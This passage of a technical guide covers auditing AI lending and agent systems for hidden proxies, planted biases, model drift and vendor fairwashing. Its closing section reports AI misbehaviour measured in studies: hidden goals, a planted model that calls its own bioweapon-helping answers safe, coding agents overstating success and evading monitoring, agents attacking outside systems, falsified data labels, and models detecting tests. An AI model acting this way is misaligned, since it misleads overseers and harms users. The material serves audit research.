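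In Barach's test on census data, reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% for a review based on group membership. This comparison favours the method because Barach defined harm as a decision that changes under the same adjustment the method uses. The suspected proxies also included sex and race themselves, which are far easier to neutralise than clues scattered across many inputs. Correcting the flagged decisions still did not equalise the groups' selection rates, because the supposedly legitimate inputs also carried information about group membership.

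### Rules planted in 720 language models

Real models are harder to interpret than a rule about income and postcode, so researchers plant known rules in language models and score different methods on recovering them. For the *Pando* benchmark, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to decide yes or no on whether to buy a car, whether to choose a film or whether a request violated a policy. Each case had ten fields, such as a car's price, colour and fuel economy. Each copy learned its own decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on one to four of those fields.

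The researchers also controlled how the models explained their decisions. They trained a third of the models to give correct explanations, a third to give confident explanations that named only irrelevant fields, and the rest to give decisions without explanations.

An auditing program then received ten random cases with the model's decisions. One language model guessed the rule, and another used that guess to predict the decisions in 90 new cases. Some versions of the program also received the model's explanation or the output of one tool for inspecting its internals. The table shows the percentage of new decisions each version predicted correctly, with a 90% margin of error of about 2 points.

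| What the auditor received besides ten decisions | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
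| Nothing, but a vote among possible decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the models' explanations were correct, asking for them was the best method. When they were not, the two gradient methods produced the gain of 3 to 5 points mentioned earlier. One uses gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each part of the input would shift the answer. The other, relevance patching, refines the same idea. The other three tools made almost no difference. The logit lens translates a model's intermediate activations into words, a sparse autoencoder splits them into features with short descriptions, and circuit tracing maps how features pass information towards the answer.

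The method in the last row uses no language model and no access to internals. A program generates 200,000 candidate decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten decisions, and predicts by a vote among the rest. On the models with misleading explanations, this method came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. It had an unfair advantage because its search was limited to small decision trees, the correct form of the rule. Even so, better analysis of the outputs could provide some of the benefit that internal access gave in this experiment.

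Accuracy also understates what the gradient methods found, because the auditor often identified the right fields but not the exact cut-offs, such as the price above which the output is no. On the models without explanations, when the auditor used relevance patching, 90% of the fields it named were part of the rule, compared with 69% when it used the decisions alone. It also found 74% of the relevant fields, compared with 59%. A lender that wants to know whether postcode affects decisions would care more about these figures than about the cut-offs.

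To explain why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores each tool gave the fields. With relevance patching, whether a field belonged to the rule explained about 56% of the variation in its score. With the logit lens, it explained about 2%, while which field it was explained 47%. The logit lens gave some fields high scores in every model, whether or not the model used them. Like a probe, it detected information encoded from the input even when that information didn't drive the decision.

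The tools that worked are the ones most similar to a paired input test. An auditor who receives scores can measure something similar to a gradient by changing one field at a time. To decide which fields mattered, Zhong and colleagues varied each one 10,000 times while keeping the others fixed, and counted it as relevant if the decision changed more than 1% of the time. This recovered the planted fields.

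The auditing program had only ten cases and could not choose them. With three cases, relevance patching beat using the decisions alone by 10 points, but the advantage shrank as the number of cases grew. A deployer who can send thousands of carefully chosen queries is in a much better position.

Every method did poorly on harder rules. On models without explanations, relevance patching raised accuracy from 84% to 90% for rules with two fields but only from 57% to 61% for rules with four, where random guessing would score about 50%. The number of fields is only a rough measure of difficulty. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined 80 of the models and found that half of the two-field rules could be reproduced exactly with one field, because both branches of a test led to the same answer.

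They also ran relevance patching five times on one model with a three-field rule. The program produced a different rule almost every time, and its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. Averages over hundreds of models smooth out this variation, but an auditor testing one vendor's model should repeat any audit that relies on a language model to interpret the evidence.

### Planted biases in medical models

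Wang and colleagues also planted biases closer to those a hospital might worry about. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical questions so that a patient's race, sex or age would sway the answer. They kept the 163 copies that gave the biased answer often when the patient had the relevant trait and much less often otherwise.

| Planted bias | Models | Biased answers whose reasoning cites the trait | Auditor's success from outputs alone |
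|---|---|---|---|
| Lower doses for Asian patients | 61 | 79% | Highest |
| Diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women | 59 | 44% | Middle |
| More aggressive treatment for young patients | 43 | 9% | Lowest |

The auditor was another language model, in a setup similar to that of AuditBench, a collection of models with planted behaviours. It started with ten of the audited model's answers, three of which involved the relevant trait, and could then ask up to 15 questions, including medical cases it wrote itself. A judge graded the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5.

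The training had taught the models which answer to choose but not how to explain it. The auditor tended to succeed more often when the models' reasoning mentioned the bias more often, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Much of that correlation may come from differences between the three biases, which also differ in other ways. Still, it suggests that the auditor succeeded mainly by finding the bias stated in the models' reasoning.

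Internal tools didn't reliably make up for missing explanations. All three tools tested helped with race, the easiest bias to detect. But on age, one of them, which pushes the model's activations towards honesty, lowered the auditor's score by 0.21 points. In one case, the altered model mentioned lithium, a drug that did not appear in the question. The auditor suspected a bias towards prescribing lithium for bipolar disorder and never tested age.

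These results could easily lead a hospital to underestimate black-box testing. An experiment should find the bias easily, even though the auditor had trouble finding it through conversation. The auditor used only 3.4 of its 15 turns on average, and it was not required to vary the patient's age systematically. The models that the researchers kept gave the age-biased answer to at least 60% of young patients and at most 30% of comparable older ones. At the lender's error rates, about 85 paired cases would be enough to detect a difference that large, or about 140 if age were one of 20 cues being tested.

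Paired inputs can also reveal biases that nobody planted. In the loan test by Arcuschin and colleagues, they showed that Claude Sonnet 4 favoured applicants from minority religions, although only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped cited religion.

Results on planted behaviours may not apply well to ordinary models. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small language models to have one of three harmless habits, such as steering conversations about food towards Italian dishes. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Even so, tools that examine a model's internals revealed the habit much more easily with some training methods than with others. The tools often found less when the researchers mixed the habit into a model's original training data, which is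 closer to how a real model would acquire it.

The success rates of internal tools on planted behaviours may therefore overstate how well they would work on real ones. This affects paired tests less, since they depend on what the model does, not on how training stored the behaviour. But most planted behaviours are also stronger than real ones, and how often auditors find a 30-point effect doesn't show how often they would find a 3-point one.

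### Which tests to run, and in what order

The table compares the main options. The sample sizes use the lender's error rates and the assumptions in earlier sections.

| Method | Access | Group labels | Cost | Claim it supports | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio | Logged decisions | Needed | 6,100 people per group to detect a 3-point gap | Outcomes differ between groups | Flags legitimate differences; misses uses that cancel out |
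| Dependence test given allowed factors | Logs that include those factors | Needed | 7,700 people per group, or more | Outcomes differ among comparable people | Flags a model if a legitimate factor is missing; misses a proxy on the allowed list |
| Paired input test | Queries | Not needed | 1,700 pairs per cue for a 3-point effect | The changed input affects decisions | Misses cues nobody changes; edits may change too much |
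| Probe | Embeddings or activations | Needed | 430 test cases if the AUC is 0.60, plus training cases | The model encodes the feature | Flags information the model ignores |
| Removal experiment | Full weights, or the vendor's help | Needed | Engineering time and several controls | The model uses what it encodes | Removes related legitimate information |
| Reading explanations | Text outputs | Not needed | Very little | None, but it suggests cues to test | Misses influences the model doesn't mention |

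The figure for probes comes from a formula in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), which argues that auditors should plan a probe's sample size as they would for any other test. If the best AUC the probe could reach is AUC*, the number of test cases should be at least

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / [3(AUC* − ½)²],

where z₁ and z₂ depend on the acceptable rates of false alarms and misses. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 2.5% chance of a miss, they are 1.64 and 1.96. An AUC of 0.55 would then need about 1,700 test cases. The requirement roughly doubles if the auditor pools results from cross-validation, in which every case takes a turn in the test set. An auditor who tests fewer cases and finds nothing should report that the test was too small, not that the model is clean.

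For a lender that has group labels, a sensible order is:

1. **Analyse the logs.** Compare approval rates overall, then among people with the same allowed factors. Repeat the second comparison with each suspected proxy added. B's gap falls from 60 points to zero when postcode is added, which makes postcode the first thing to test. The second result is a clue to the cause and must not count as a pass.
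2. **Choose the cues.** Use the input screen described earlier to find inputs that reveal group membership, and add any that the model's explanations mention.
3. **Run paired tests on every cue, even if the logs look clean.** Otherwise the lender would miss models like D, and models whose use of a proxy cancels out in the overall rates. Include neutral edits and a few combinations of cues.
4. **Check whether the flips explain the gap.** In B, the flag lowers the average approval rate by 50 points and is 60 points more common in group Z, which accounts for a gap of 30 points. That is the whole difference between the groups' approval rates. In C, the flag accounts for none of the 20-point gap, so the auditor should look at income.
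5. **Ask for internal access if a gap remains unexplained.** A probe can then suggest where to look, and a removal experiment can test whether the model uses what the probe finds.

The calculation in the fourth step is exact here because income is unrelated to postcode. In real data, the auditor should estimate each cue's effect within each group of people who have similar allowed factors, and expect the total to match the gap only roughly.

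A lender without group labels should start with the paired tests, which don't need them. It can then collect labels for a sample of applicants to measure how much more common each influential cue is in one group than in another. If it can run only one kind of test, it should choose paired tests to find a proxy, or the logs to find out how many people a disparity affects.

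## Confirming a finding and checking that it holds for the model in use

Suppose the lender's paired tests show that changing an applicant's postcode changes the vendor's decision. Before the lender confronts the vendor, the auditor should check that the effect is real, find out what causes it and estimate how many people it affects.

### Repeating the test and tracing the effect

The auditor should repeat the test on new cases, because a search across many cues tends to overestimate the small effects it finds. In the automated search described earlier, a true effect of 3 percentage points that passed the test would be estimated at 4.4 points on average. A second test of that one cue doesn't have this bias, and at the lender's error rates it needs about 1,700 new pairs.

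If the cue is a name, the repeat test also needs new names, because the effect may differ from one pair of names to another. If it varies with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average effect across ten pairs has a standard error of about 1 point, however many résumés the auditor sends.

If the auditor changed several inputs at once, they next need to find out which of them matter. If only one of 16 inputs matters, the auditor can find it in four rounds by restoring half of the remaining suspects each time. This can fail when any one of several inputs is enough to produce the same decision. For example, if a model refuses anyone with a flagged postcode or a flagged occupation, changing only one of them won't change the decision for an applicant who has both. The auditor should therefore test each input alone and again with the other suspects already changed.

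An allowed factor missing from the comparison can explain a gap in the logs, so the auditor should ask the vendor to name the factor and then add it to the comparison on new data. A missing factor can't explain a paired result, because the two inputs differ only in the edit, but the edit itself may have changed an allowed factor. For example, if the vendor's model looks up local house prices from the postcode, changing the postcode may also change the house price. If the specification allows house prices, the auditor can swap postcodes that have similar prices but different racial mixes.

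Finally, the auditor should convert the effect into a number of people. Suppose 12,000 of the lender's applicants each year have a flagged postcode, and the flag lowers their approval rate by 3 points. The model then refuses 360 people a year because of where they live. If the two decisions differ in one pair in ten, a test with 1,700 pairs gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 4.5 points, or 180 to 540 people. The pairs should come from applicants who have the flag, because the effect depends on how many of them are near the cut-off.

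### Reporting a negative result

A finding of "no evidence of bias" could come from a precise test or from one too small to detect a bias that matters. Suppose the auditor changes the postcode in 500 applications, the decision changes in one pair in ten, and the approval rate moves by 0.4 points. The 95% interval is −2.4 to 3.2 points, which extends past the lender's 3-point limit, so the result doesn't clear the model. At the error rates the lender allows for the test, it could reliably detect only effects of 5.5 points or more. With 1,700 pairs and the same estimate, the interval would be −1.1 to 1.9 points, and the model would pass.

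A fair report of the smaller test would give the estimate, the interval and the 5.5 points, and call the result inconclusive. It would also state that the test covered only postcode, list every other cue the auditor tried, and give the date and the model version.

### The same name a year later

The date matters because vendors change their models. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how much an audit result can change in a year. Facchini prompted language models from five providers for a decision on whether to invest in a start-up and how much. Within each comparison, the pitch was the same and the founders differed only in name, pronouns and university. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls in total.

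The main bias was a preference for founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua over founders from less prestigious universities in the same countries. This preference was large enough to track over time. University is not a protected attribute, and Facchini doesn't claim the preference is unfair.

Only one of the four models tested in 2025 was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later. Facchini sent that model, a dated version of GPT-4.1, the same prompts again. Its premium for elite universities fell from €16,950 to €12,966, or from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and its premium for French names over white American ones disappeared. A joint test of all nine measured effects showed that the pattern had changed (p = 0.005). But when Facchini treated the 36 founder names as the sample, rather than the thousands of calls, no single change was significant after correction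 for multiple tests.

When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the same model gave a premium of 0.38, so the change over a year looks like more than noise. The cause is unclear. The provider may have replaced the model or changed how it ran it, and the 2025 records don't show which model answered. The premium for another model, Claude Fable 5.1, rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, though the model's name stayed the same. Facchini repeated the test only once for each model, so we don't know how much these figures normally vary between runs.

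A non-significant change can prove little. In the same study, Facchini could rule out a change of 0.2 standard deviations for five of the nine effects for GPT-4.1, but could not rule out a change of 0.1 for any of them.

Replacement models still favored founders from elite universities, but in a different way. In 2025, DeepSeek's model funded these founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, when it funded them, gave them €30,435 more than other funded founders. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only €9,403 more. An auditor who tracked only the amounts would have reported that the bias had shrunk by two-thirds. For three of the four providers, including DeepSeek, Facchini tested the old and new models a year apart, so the comparison can't separate the effect of changing the model from the effects of other changes over that year.

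The premium was positive in all 16 runs of the main test. In October 2026, Facchini tried six models on six different pitches, and the premium was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. An old audit is therefore a good guide to which cues to test on a new model, at least for this task, but it does not reliably predict the size of the effects.

New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit for up to a year. None of the providers in Facchini's study promised a year's notice of a model change. Their stated notice periods ranged from nothing to six months, and in both cases that Facchini could check, the provider had promised six months and gave three. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. No contract in the study guaranteed a stable model, but the study relied on public documents, and large customers may have negotiated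 better terms.

### Checking which model is answering

An ordinary credit-scoring model gives the same score whenever it receives the same application, so the lender can detect updates by resubmitting the same 300 applications every month. If an update changes 1% of decisions, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 decisions will change. Comparing scores can detect smaller changes than comparing decisions, because almost any update will alter some scores.

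A language model's answers vary at random, so the lender has to compare distributions of answers. *DiFR* (2025) describes one approach, in which the lender samples answers from the vendor's interface and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets differ more than chance would allow. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents an alternative, in which the lender takes one answer per prompt from the vendor and ranks it among many answers from the trusted copy. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

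Both tests need a trusted copy, so they suit products that run on open-weight models. For a closed model, the lender can compare current answers with those it saved during the audit. This can reveal a change since the audit, but not whether the audited model was the one the vendor advertised.

These tests can miss a change or raise a false alarm. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the sample comparison usually missed a switch to a compressed version of a small model, and that legitimate differences in the software that runs a model can trigger false alarms. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that even a correct alarm doesn't show which part of the service changed or whether anyone changed it on purpose. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which tested resellers of well-known models, warns that a pass covers only the sampled prompts. After an alarm, the lender should therefore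 repeat its paired tests, which measure the effect it cares about.

In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) propose planning for updates during the audit. The vendor tells the auditor which models it might switch to. The auditor estimates the current gap in approval rates from the existing model's decisions, then looks for models on the vendor's list with the same gap. Finding one such model is easier than finding all of them, which is impossible if the list includes models flexible enough to fit any pattern. The method depends on the vendor disclosing its plans. It also checks only that the gap stays the same, so a switch from a model that uses income to one that uses postcode could pass.

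### Vendors that treat audit queries differently

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists as an advantage of black-box audits that their results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. This is true only if the vendor gives auditors the same answers as everyone else. Researchers call it fairwashing when a vendor makes its model look fair to auditors although it is unfair to the people it affects. A separate problem is that some language models can recognise a test without the vendor's help.

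A vendor could give auditors fairer answers than it gives everyone else. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues proved in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor can't detect this from the audit answers alone, because a model that really is fair could have given the same answers. The auditor therefore needs evidence from a source the vendor doesn't control.

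A vendor can also answer every audit query honestly and replace the model afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, assumed that the new model must repeat the old answers, since the auditor could resend the same queries. If the model is a single income cut-off, one query just above it and one just below determine every other decision. But if the model can fit any pattern of decisions, the audited answers don't constrain its other decisions. Godinot and colleagues proved that in that case no method of choosing queries beats random sampling. Their experiments on common types of model confirmed that flexible models are harder to audit robustly. The lender should therefore send new cases from time to time, as well as the fixed set.

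#### Comparing audit answers with real decisions

In a two-source audit, the auditor compares the answers from the audit interface with decisions that real applicants received. Researchers have used similar comparisons to find discrepancies between the data TikTok gave researchers and what its public interface showed. A lender is better placed than a regulator to do this because it receives the real decisions directly. It can resubmit 300 recent applications through the audit interface and check whether any answers differ. If the vendor alters 1% of its audit answers, the lender has a 95% chance of catching at least one altered answer.

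This works only if the two sources should agree exactly. When the auditor has to fill in missing information, for example by guessing an applicant's sex from a first name, even an honest vendor's answers will not always match. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues first estimate how often an honest vendor's answers would fail to match. They tested a rule that guesses sex from the last letter of French names and is right 94.2% of the time. With 127 comparisons, an honest vendor would produce about 7 mismatches, and 13 or more would be suspicious. A vendor that altered 10% of its answers would produce about 19, and the auditor would catch it about 94% of the time.

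The auditor needs an estimate, made without relying on the vendor, of how often mismatches would occur if the vendor were honest. A vendor that supplied this rate could overstate it, making the answers it had altered look like ordinary noise.

The researchers simulated an unfair income model whose answers about women were altered until it appeared to satisfy the four-fifths rule. They report detecting this 70% of the time with 127 comparisons out of 750 queries. But their own formula implies almost certain detection at the alteration rate they give, 32%. A lender should therefore calculate its own sample size instead of relying on the 70%. It should also check that the vendor didn't update the model between the two sets of answers, since an update would also produce mismatches.

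#### Comparing audit answers with known outcomes

An auditor without access to real decisions can test the model on cases with known correct answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a vendor who alters answers to make the groups look equal will usually make more mistakes. If the audit answers are less accurate than unaltered answers should be, the auditor has reason to suspect manipulation.

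The auditor must collect these cases privately, because a vendor that knows them can choose answers that look both fair and accurate. The method also can't work if the correct answers show no gap between the groups, because the vendor can then make the model look fair without making it less accurate.

In experiments on census records and photographs of celebrities, a vendor could still hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. Sending more queries, up to 5,000, stopped vendors from hiding the gap only in the easiest task, telling whether a person was smiling. Models from honest vendors are all very accurate at that task, so extra mistakes stand out.

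A vendor can hide altered answers more easily when the task is hard. Suppose it closes a 20-point gap between two equally large groups by altering a fifth of the model's answers about one group, which is 10% of all answers. If those are borderline cases that the model gets right 60% of the time, it will get 40% of them right after the change. Its overall accuracy falls by only 2 points, and the auditor could easily conclude that the model is just slightly weaker. Predicting loan defaults is one such hard task. The lender also knows the outcomes only for people who received a loan, so comparing audit answers with real decisions should work better for the lender than checking accuracy.

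### What to ask of the vendor

The easiest time to obtain records and access is before signing the contract. The table lists what a lender might ask for.

| Request | What the lender can do with it | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The model version, recorded with every answer | Match each decision to an audit | Changes in how the vendor runs the same version |
| Notice of every change, with the old version still available | Test both versions before switching | Changes the vendor considers too minor to announce |
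| Logs of live inputs and decisions | Compare real decisions with audit answers | Whether the logs are complete |
| A probe and removal experiment under the auditor's supervision | Test whether the model encodes and uses race | Whether the removal also deleted legitimate information |
| White-box access for a third party | Examine the model with any available tool | Problems that current tools can't find |

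Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need the last of these, along with access to training data and documents. They also point out that an auditor with black-box access can't study the parts of a system separately. If a filter screens the model's outputs, for example, the auditor sees only the combined result. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Black-box results also give little guidance on how to repair a model, and a weak audit can lead people to trust a system more than they should.

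Internal access can also provide evidence that something is absent. Casper and colleagues describe a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. If no classifier can tell from the model's internal representations whether a user is liberal or conservative, the model is unlikely to treat the two differently. But the medical studies showed that a simple classifier can miss information that a more flexible one finds.

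The lender's case for white-box access is weaker than this argument suggests. Casper and colleagues wrote mainly about the most advanced AI systems, where auditors search for rare failures among a vast number of possible inputs. The lender has a specific question about postcode, which paired tests can answer. The lender should insist on the first three requests and press for the other two if a gap remains unexplained.

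Vendors have several reasons to refuse. Auditors might leak the model or trade secrets, and an audit could expose poor performance or careless risk management, which could damage the vendor's reputation or make it legally liable. When lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system than reading its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example.

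Casper and colleagues think that safeguards can reduce the risk of leaks to roughly the level that a vendor already accepts from its own employees. Auditors could run their tools through an interface that never releases the weights, develop tests on a mock model for the vendor to run on the real one, or work at the vendor's offices, as inspectors do at nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, which are standard in financial auditing, would add legal protection. But these safeguards don't address a vendor's fear of what the audit might find, and Casper and colleagues expect vendors to keep limiting access unless the law requires more.

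### What the lender can change itself

If the finding holds up, the lender can withhold the input, ask the vendor to adjust it, change how it uses the scores or stop using the model.

#### Withholding or adjusting an input

Leaving the postcode blank can count against applicants if the vendor's model treats missing data as a warning sign. The lender could instead send the same postcode for everyone, but the result depends on which postcode it sends. Model B approves only people with a high income and an unflagged postcode, so sending an unflagged postcode for everyone raises approvals to 50% in both groups, while sending a flagged one means nobody is approved. Other inputs may carry the same information as the postcode, so the lender should repeat its tests after the change.

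Removing the input properly requires the vendor to retrain the model, which usually lowers its accuracy. Nirek Sharma measured this loss in a model that used Californian census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The distributional proxy test had flagged education as a proxy for one racial category. People in that category made up about 12% of the data but 29% of those without a high-school diploma. Removing education lowered the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887.

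Sharma instead proposes adjusting the input. A second model uses a person's other inputs to move the education value up or down. Its training penalises large changes and any range of values in which the group is heavily concentrated. The training needs group labels, but the lender doesn't need them when it scores applicants.

| Version of the education input | Highest share of the group at any level | Gain in AUC over removing education |
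|---|---|---|
| Original | 29% | 0.0102 |
| Light adjustment | 24% | 0.0091 |
| Medium adjustment | 16% | 0.0079 |
| Strong adjustment | 14% | 0.0052 |
| Random noise instead | 15% | −0.0004 |

The adjusted versions kept between 51% and 89% of the AUC gain from education. Random noise hid the group about as well as the strong adjustment did, but it lost the entire gain.

Sharma retrained the income model for each version, which a lender can't do with a model it doesn't own. If the lender fed adjusted values to the vendor's existing model, the results could be quite different from these. The method also adjusts one input at a time, so the adjusted input may still reveal race when combined with others. Sharma notes that the law on such adjustments is unsettled.

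#### Changing the cut-off

The lender often controls the cut-off even when it can't change the model. Suppose a flagged postcode lowers an applicant's score by 0.05, and the lender approves scores of 0.60 or more. Applicants rejected only because of the flag therefore score between 0.55 and 0.60. Lowering the cut-off to 0.55 would approve them all, but also everyone else in that range, including people from unflagged postcodes whose scores were accurate. A more precise remedy is to have staff review the applications in that range without seeing the postcode.

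Using a lower cut-off for one race could equalise approval rates, but race would then directly affect the decision, which is what the lender is trying to prevent. A lower cut-off for everyone would avoid this, but it would leave the proxy in place and move its effect to people with lower scores.

#### Ending use

If the effect exceeds the limit in the specification and the vendor won't retrain the model, the lender should stop using it for these decisions. Any replacement needs the same tests, starting with the cue that caused the problem. The lender should keep query access to the old model until it has rescored past refusals with a neutral postcode. Otherwise it can't reliably identify the 360 people a year whom the model refused because of where they live.

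## How a hidden goal differs from a hidden proxy

Suppose the lender adds an agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps and can use tools such as email. The agent collects each mortgage applicant's documents, answers questions and recommends a home insurer. The lender worries that the agent favours one insurer, K, for reasons it does not disclose. That would be a hidden goal, an undisclosed aim that steers a model's behaviour. Frontier models, the most capable AI systems, could also have hidden goals, and these could do much more harm than recommending the wrong insurer.

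### What the two problems share

Whether a model has a hidden goal or uses a hidden proxy, an undisclosed factor affects its outputs, its explanations may omit that factor, and the auditor sees only its behaviour. Most of the terms used for proxies therefore have a counterpart for hidden goals.

| Testing for a proxy | Testing for a hidden goal | The insurance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden feature | The goal, or the party it favours | Insurer K |
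| Proxy | The cue that brings out the behaviour | An applicant who seems unlikely to compare prices |
| Allowed factors | Legitimate reasons for the behaviour | Price and cover |
| Dependence test | Comparing how often each party benefits in similar cases | Each insurer's share of recommendations at the same price and cover |
| Paired input test | Changing who benefits, or whether the model seems to be observed | Swapping the insurers' names on two quotes |

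A proxy is only loosely similar to a cue, because a proxy gives the model information about a person, while a cue indicates that the situation suits the model's goal.

If the agent recommends K whichever of the two quotes carries K's name, price and cover can't be the reason. But the agent may favour K only because it read more about K during training. Evidence of a goal would be stronger if the agent also helped K in other ways, such as by describing rival policies less favourably in emails.

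### The goal may be unknown

The lender knows from the law that race is a forbidden feature, but an auditor looking for a hidden goal has no list of the goals an agent might have. This weakens dependence tests and probes most, because both need cases labelled with the feature in question. Paired tests don't need labels, but the auditor still has to decide what to swap.

At the lender's error rates, testing one suspected goal takes about 1,700 pairs. Testing 1,000 of them, with a correction for multiple tests, takes about 4,000 pairs each, or 4 million in total. Even then, the real goal may not be on the list.

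*Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes a game in which one team trained two similar models, one of them partly on data containing harmful behaviour, and another team had to identify the compromised one. With hints, methods that search for inputs that make a model fail identified the compromised image classifier every time. Few of the methods had an equivalent for language models, and effective audits of those models needed some hint about the bad behaviour.

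### The behaviour may be rare

A proxy usually affects many decisions, and even model D's rarely used proxy changed 1 pair in 100, but a goal may affect behaviour only when an unusual opportunity arises. That rarity weakens every method that relies on a sample of ordinary cases, whether the auditor takes them from logs or writes them.

If a behaviour shows in a fraction p of queries, the chance of missing it in n independent queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

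n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

An auditor therefore needs about 300 queries to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that appears in 1% of them, and about 300,000 for one that appears in 1 in 100,000. By the same formula, if 10,000 queries produce no bad behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. A service that answers a million queries a day could then have 300 incidents a day.

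Recent measurements show that real rates vary widely. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) found severe cases of overstated success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, and severe cases of evading monitoring in around another 2%. The other rates in the table come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the evaluation group Apollo Research.

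| Behaviour | Observed rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking outside systems in a simulated security exercise, when the instructions don't mention internet access | 60 of 499 | 25 |
| Severely overstating success in real coding sessions | About 2% | 150 |
| Attacking outside systems when the instructions more explicitly rule out internet access | 2 of 500 | 750 |
| Falsifying data labels in a simulated research task | 17 of 10,000 | 1,800 |
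| Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks, as flagged by a monitor | 34 of 54,218 | 4,800 |

These figures are rough, especially where the counts are small. Two cases in 500 are compatible with a true rate from 0.05% to 1.4%.

The auditor also has to recognise the behaviour when it appears. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 queries will appear about three times in 300,000. If the program that checks the answers mistakenly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones, it will also raise about 300 false alarms.

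#### What knowing the cue changes

Suppose the insurance agent recommends K over a cheaper, equally good policy only when an applicant mentions a recent bereavement. One applicant in 10,000 mentions one, and the agent makes the worse recommendation in 10% of those cases. Among ordinary applications, p is 1/10,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 100,000, so the auditor needs 300,000 of them. If the auditor mentions a bereavement in every test application, p is 10% and 30 are enough. About 120 pairs of applications, one with the bereavement and one without, would then very probably show that the bereavement was the cause.

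A good list of guesses helps too. Trying 1,000 possible cues 30 times each takes 30,000 queries, a tenth of what random sampling needs. But if the agent misbehaves only when two cues appear together, the tester has to try 499,500 pairs. Trying each pair 30 times would take about 15 million queries, and random sampling would need fewer as long as the pair occurs naturally at the same rate as the single cue.

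Researchers have built a model whose fault appears only when two conditions are combined. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), from the research group FAR.AI, describes a model that accurately judged the safety of nearly all answers but always called its own answers safe when they helped with biological weapons. No label told it which answers were its own. An auditor who tested it only on other models' answers about biological weapons and its own answers about dangerous chemicals would have found nothing wrong.

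### Agents act over long sequences

A scoring model gives one number per case, so the auditor can count how often changing the input flips the decision. This is harder with an agent, because two runs of the same task soon diverge even when the input is unchanged. If they have a 1% chance of diverging at each step, 87% of pairs will diverge within 200 steps.

Long sequences therefore weaken paired tests that compare runs step by step. The auditor can still choose an outcome in advance, such as which insurer gets the business, and compare it across many runs. This comparison will miss harm the auditor didn't think to measure, and each run costs much more than generating a credit score.

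A sequence of actions can also serve a goal even when every step looks harmless. The insurance agent might ask five insurers for quotes and send a reminder only to K. No single email breaks a rule, but comparing reminders across 200 applications would reveal the pattern. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI concluded that safeguards must assess the goal of a sequence of actions as well as whether each action is allowed.

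Replaying real work is one way to limit the divergence. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* keeps the earlier part of a real conversation fixed and has the new model continue from there. This gives two versions of a test the same history. However, the new model didn't take those earlier steps, so the method can miss a plan the model would have started during them.

### A model may recognise the test

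An ordinary credit model computes scores the same way for real and invented applicants, but a frontier model may detect that a query is a test and respond differently. That weakens every method that uses queries the auditor wrote, including paired tests and large random samples.

#### Whether models can tell

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 language models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Their AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest closed model from each of three developers did better than its predecessors. Direct questions probably overstate how often a model would notice a test without being asked. The real conversations came from public sources, and their writing style affected the answers. All the models judged transcripts written by one Claude model to be more like real use than those written by other models.

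In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the activations of six models also distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts, with an AUC above 0.7 in every model. As with race in X-rays, this shows that the models encode the difference, but it doesn't show that they use it.

#### How often they do so unprompted

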